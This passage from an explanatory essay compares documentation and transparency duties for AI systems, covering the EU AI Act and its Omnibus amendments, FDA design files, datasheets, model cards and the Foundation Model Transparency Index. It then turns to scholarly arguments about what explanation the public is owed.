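These duties were to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus moved them to December 2, 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Smaller companies may fill in a simplified form, which the Commission still has to design.

A system already on the market when the rules start to apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. If the provider sells the first copy of SmartCredit in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies for years without writing the file. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It is reasonable to spare companies from reconstructing old decisions, but the exemption means that the systems whose makers are most likely to have moved on to other work may have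 no documentation.

The rules wouldn't cover the pollen network either, but for different reasons. Counting pollen isn't on the high-risk list, and the amended text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Scientists who inherit one another's models must therefore rely mostly on voluntary practice and on what journals require.

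The Omnibus does strengthen one duty towards companies that adapt someone else's system. If a company's changes make the system high-risk, that company becomes the new provider. The original provider must then give it sufficient technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and let it test the system. Original providers can be fined for ignoring this duty, but they can avoid it by stating clearly that nobody should turn their system into a high-risk one.

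Another change shows how far the Act is from the archivists' standard. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest AI companies, gains the power to inspect certain systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Its inspectors may copy the company's records and ask staff to explain them, and it can order the company to keep data and documents the Office needs for checking compliance. These powers suit an inspector, who can ask an engineer what a record means, but the same record may be useless to someone who reads it after the engineer has left.

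### Models that other companies build on

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and the Omnibus did not change their dates. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 53 requires different records for different readers. The fullest is available to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Annex XI lists its contents, including the model's architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, the key design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and cleaning of the data, and the computing power used. Companies that build products on the model get a second record, which describes what the model can and can't do. The public gets only a summary of the training content.

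The Commission's template for the public summary also covers data generated by other models. Knowing which model generated the data helps readers assess the risk of subliminal learning, because they can check whether the two models share an ancestor, but they still won't know what the other model was trained on.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers meet these duties. Developers who sign it fill in a standard form, which includes a field for how and why they made the main design choices. They keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release. The Code encourages them to consider publishing the information but doesn't require publication.

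Developers who release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to write the first two records, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Outsiders can run the model and experiment on it, but they may never learn why its developers trained it as they did. The developer of a closed model must record those reasons, but only the authorities can read them, and outsiders can't run the model themselves to experiment on it.

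### The design history file

Makers of medical devices in the United States have kept records of this kind for much longer. Under a 1996 regulation, the maker of an infusion pump, for example, had to keep a *design history file*. The file contained or pointed to the records needed to show that the company had developed the pump according to an approved plan. These records covered what the pump had to do, who had reviewed the design and when, how the pump performed in tests, and what the company changed later. The requirement also applied to software, including networks that read medical scans.

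On February 2, 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced these rules with new ones based on ISO 13485, an international standard for medical devices. Instead of a "design history file", companies now keep a *design and development file* for each type or family of device, with much the same contents. They must keep their records for the lifetime of the device, as they define it, and for at least two years after releasing it. If a hospital uses a scanner for twenty years, this suits a later user better than the European requirement of ten years. FDA inspectors can read the file, but patients and outside scientists can usually see only a short public summary.

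The file had to contain less history than its old name suggested. Its purpose was to prove that the company had followed its plan, and the requirements applied only once formal design work began. A company could try a second camera during early experiments, give it up because the company's network failed on the images, and comply with the rules without recording any of this. A hospital that later bought the same camera would have to discover the problem for itself.

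### What developers publish voluntarily

Two voluntary formats come closer to what the museum needs. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that everyone who creates a dataset answer a list of questions about it, much as a manufacturer describes an electronic component. The questions cover why people made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and who will maintain it. If the pollen developer had answered the question about errors and redundancies, she would have had to mention the ten copies of each rare photograph, and a reader could have seen why her test scores were too high.

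In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards* for finished models. A card is a page or two long and describes what a model is for, how its makers tested it and how well it did under different conditions, including different instruments for producing the input, such as types of camera. The museum could have learned of the risk from one line on such a card before it changed its camera.

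Both formats are meant for readers outside the project, as the archivists would want, and developers often publish them. But no one is required to write or keep them, and developers decide how much to include. Even an honest developer will leave the pink stain off the card if they haven't noticed it.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores how much 13 large AI companies disclose, using 100 indicators such as whether a company says where its training data came from. Seven of the companies wrote reports on their own models and the index's researchers prepared the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM the highest score, 95, and xAI and Midjourney the lowest, 14 each.

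Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that the average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that Meta's fell from 60 to 31. Some of the drop may have occurred because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. Comparing companies within the same year gives better evidence, because the researchers scored all 13 on the same indicators. The 81-point gap between the highest and lowest scores supports Stanford HAI's conclusion that disclosure depends mainly on what each company chooses to do.

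A score also doesn't measure whether a scientist can use what a company has disclosed. Each indicator counts equally, so two companies that both score 40 could have disclosed entirely different things. One might describe its data and training in detail, and the other its usage policies and complaint handling.

### What is the public owed?

Lucie would like to know why the bank turned her down, and the Act gives her a right to an explanation of the program's role and the main elements of the decision. But in *Transparency as Design Publicity* (2021), the philosophers Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò think the public is owed an explanation that shows whether the program's aims are acceptable. They criticise explanations such as "you would have got the loan if you earned 3,000 euros more", which don't show this and make the program look simpler than it is.

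They want the makers to publish the system's goal, how they turned it into something a computer can measure, how well the system achieves it, and the evidence for this. They call this *design publicity*. Borrowing from John Rawls's work on fair procedures, they argue that each decision is justified, including the unavoidable wrong ones, if the goals and the error rate are justifiable and the bank applies the same procedure to everyone.

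Suppose the bank announces that it wants to lend to people who will repay, that it counts anyone who misses three payments in two years as a defaulter, and that 4% of its borrowers default. People can then argue about whether three missed payments is a fair measure without examining any of SmartCredit's 150,000 connections, which is a strength of the proposal. But the 4% covers only people who got a loan. The bank never learns how many of the people it refused would have repaid, so it has no direct evidence about Lucie's group. It could get some by lending to a small random sample of the people SmartCredit would refuse and publishing the results.

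Joshua Kroll also focuses on goals, and in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) he argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable. People build a system for a purpose, and before they use it someone decides that it is good enough for that purpose. Outsiders can demand to see the reasons for that decision. He thinks a company that says nobody can understand its system is confusing how the system works with the decision to use it. In his view, the opacity comes from the power that the people who run a system have over the people it affects.

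He therefore wants records that show who set the requirements and how, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and whether a harmful result came from only some of the alternatives or would have come from any design. He also wants outsiders to check the results, since they often can't get the design records. His example is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether people who have been arrested will be arrested again. By comparing its ratings with later arrests, journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people.

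The argument works well against a bank that uses its software as an excuse, but it proves less about understanding. The pollen developer judged her network fit for use because it did well on a test. She could easily have recorded that reason, but the botanist still wouldn't know how the two spruces differ. Although Kroll accepts that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally hard to understand, he thinks explaining them matters much less than careful testing and a clear account of the design. He may be right about credit scores, but testing and an account of the design wouldn't help the botanist.

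Kroll also says that information about design decisions is always available, which is most plausible while the people who made the decisions are still around. He concedes that some of these decisions are informal, and an informal reason is lost when the person who had it leaves or forgets. His argument therefore supports writing the reasons down early.

### Should explanation come before use?

Other scholars worry that rules could demand too much understanding too soon. Wareham, Romasanta and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI*, cite an example from the history of scientific computing. After the Second World War, physicists working on the hydrogen bomb couldn't calculate how neutrons would spread through the material, so they had a computer simulate many random paths and studied the distribution of results. Many theorists distrusted this "Monte Carlo" method because the programs were often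 too long to publish, were hard to run on another laboratory's machine, and didn't show a clear chain of cause and effect. Scientists still came to rely on it, and some of its results suggested new theories.

Wareham and colleagues' main recent example is AlphaFold, which doesn't explain how proteins fold in nature. When researchers built more physical constraints into an early stage of the model, its predictions got worse. Yet crystallographers found a use for it beyond its main purpose. X-ray images of a protein lack some of the information needed to work out its shape, and AlphaFold's prediction gives researchers a starting point for recovering it. Wareham and colleagues conclude that strict demands for explanation before release could prevent such discoveries. They want rules to put more weight on audits and monitoring after release, and complain that only two of the 85 articles in the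 2021 draft of the AI Act did this.

The history supports their main point, since a ban on every method nobody could fully explain would have excluded some very good ones. The history is weaker as a criticism of the Act, because Annex IV requires a provider to describe the system's general logic and give reasons for its design, which the makers of AlphaFold could have done without knowing how proteins fold. The count of two articles also omits the draft's provisions on market surveillance, which apply after a product is on sale.

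Checking a model later also depends on what people kept. Researchers could find new uses for AlphaFold because its makers had released the weights and a working program. An auditor in 2030 who wants to know why a system began to fail needs the version in use before the failure and some record of what has changed. Rules that postpone explanation therefore need stricter duties to keep evidence.

Even good records may be incomplete. Cacciatori, Fenoglio and Kazim (2023) point out in *Living with Opaque Technologies* that engineers learned to work with opaque computer simulations gradually, by trial and error. Handbooks now explain how to validate a simulation, but they still fall well short of describing how organisations actually use simulations to make decisions. This is close to Naur's view of programs, and it is a reason not to expect too much of any form, however detailed.

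### What an outside scientist could do with the records

The table compares the records by what they offer a scientist who works for neither the maker nor the government.

| Record | Can she read it? | How long must the maker keep it? | What question does it answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, technical documentation | no | ten years | does the system comply, and why is it designed this way? |
| AI Act, instructions for use | usually, for Annex III systems | ten years, as part of the documentation | how should a customer use it? |
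| AI Act, general-purpose model documentation | no, unless the maker publishes it | ten years under the Code | how did the maker build and train the model? |
| US design and development file | no | the device's lifetime, at least two years | did the maker follow its plan and test the result? |
| Datasheet | if the maker publishes it | no duty | what is in the data, and how did it get there? |
| Model card | if the maker publishes it | no duty | what is the model for, and where has it been tested? |

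None of these records would let her rerun or retrain a model, because none has to include the weights, the code and the data. The two sets of documentation under the AI Act would help her most to re-derive a design, since they must give reasons, but she can't read them. A good datasheet would help her collect similar data for a new model. She could explain an existing model better with published weights alone than with complete documentation alone, because the weights would let her experiment on the model.

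The best case is a model whose makers publish its weights, data, code and checkpoints, along with the reasons for their choices. A later scientist can then check the documents against the model, as Tang and colleagues did when they caught the mistake about Pythia's random seeds.

European authorities are better placed than the scientist because they can demand a provider's training data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. If the company still has these, the authorities could use them to test whether SmartCredit relies on something it shouldn't.

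The pollen developer could have met the archivists' standard with a datasheet, a page of reasons, her code, the photographs and the weights, which would all fit on one disk. A later scientist would still have to experiment on the network to find out how it distinguishes alder from birch, and these rules generally don't require anyone to keep the network.
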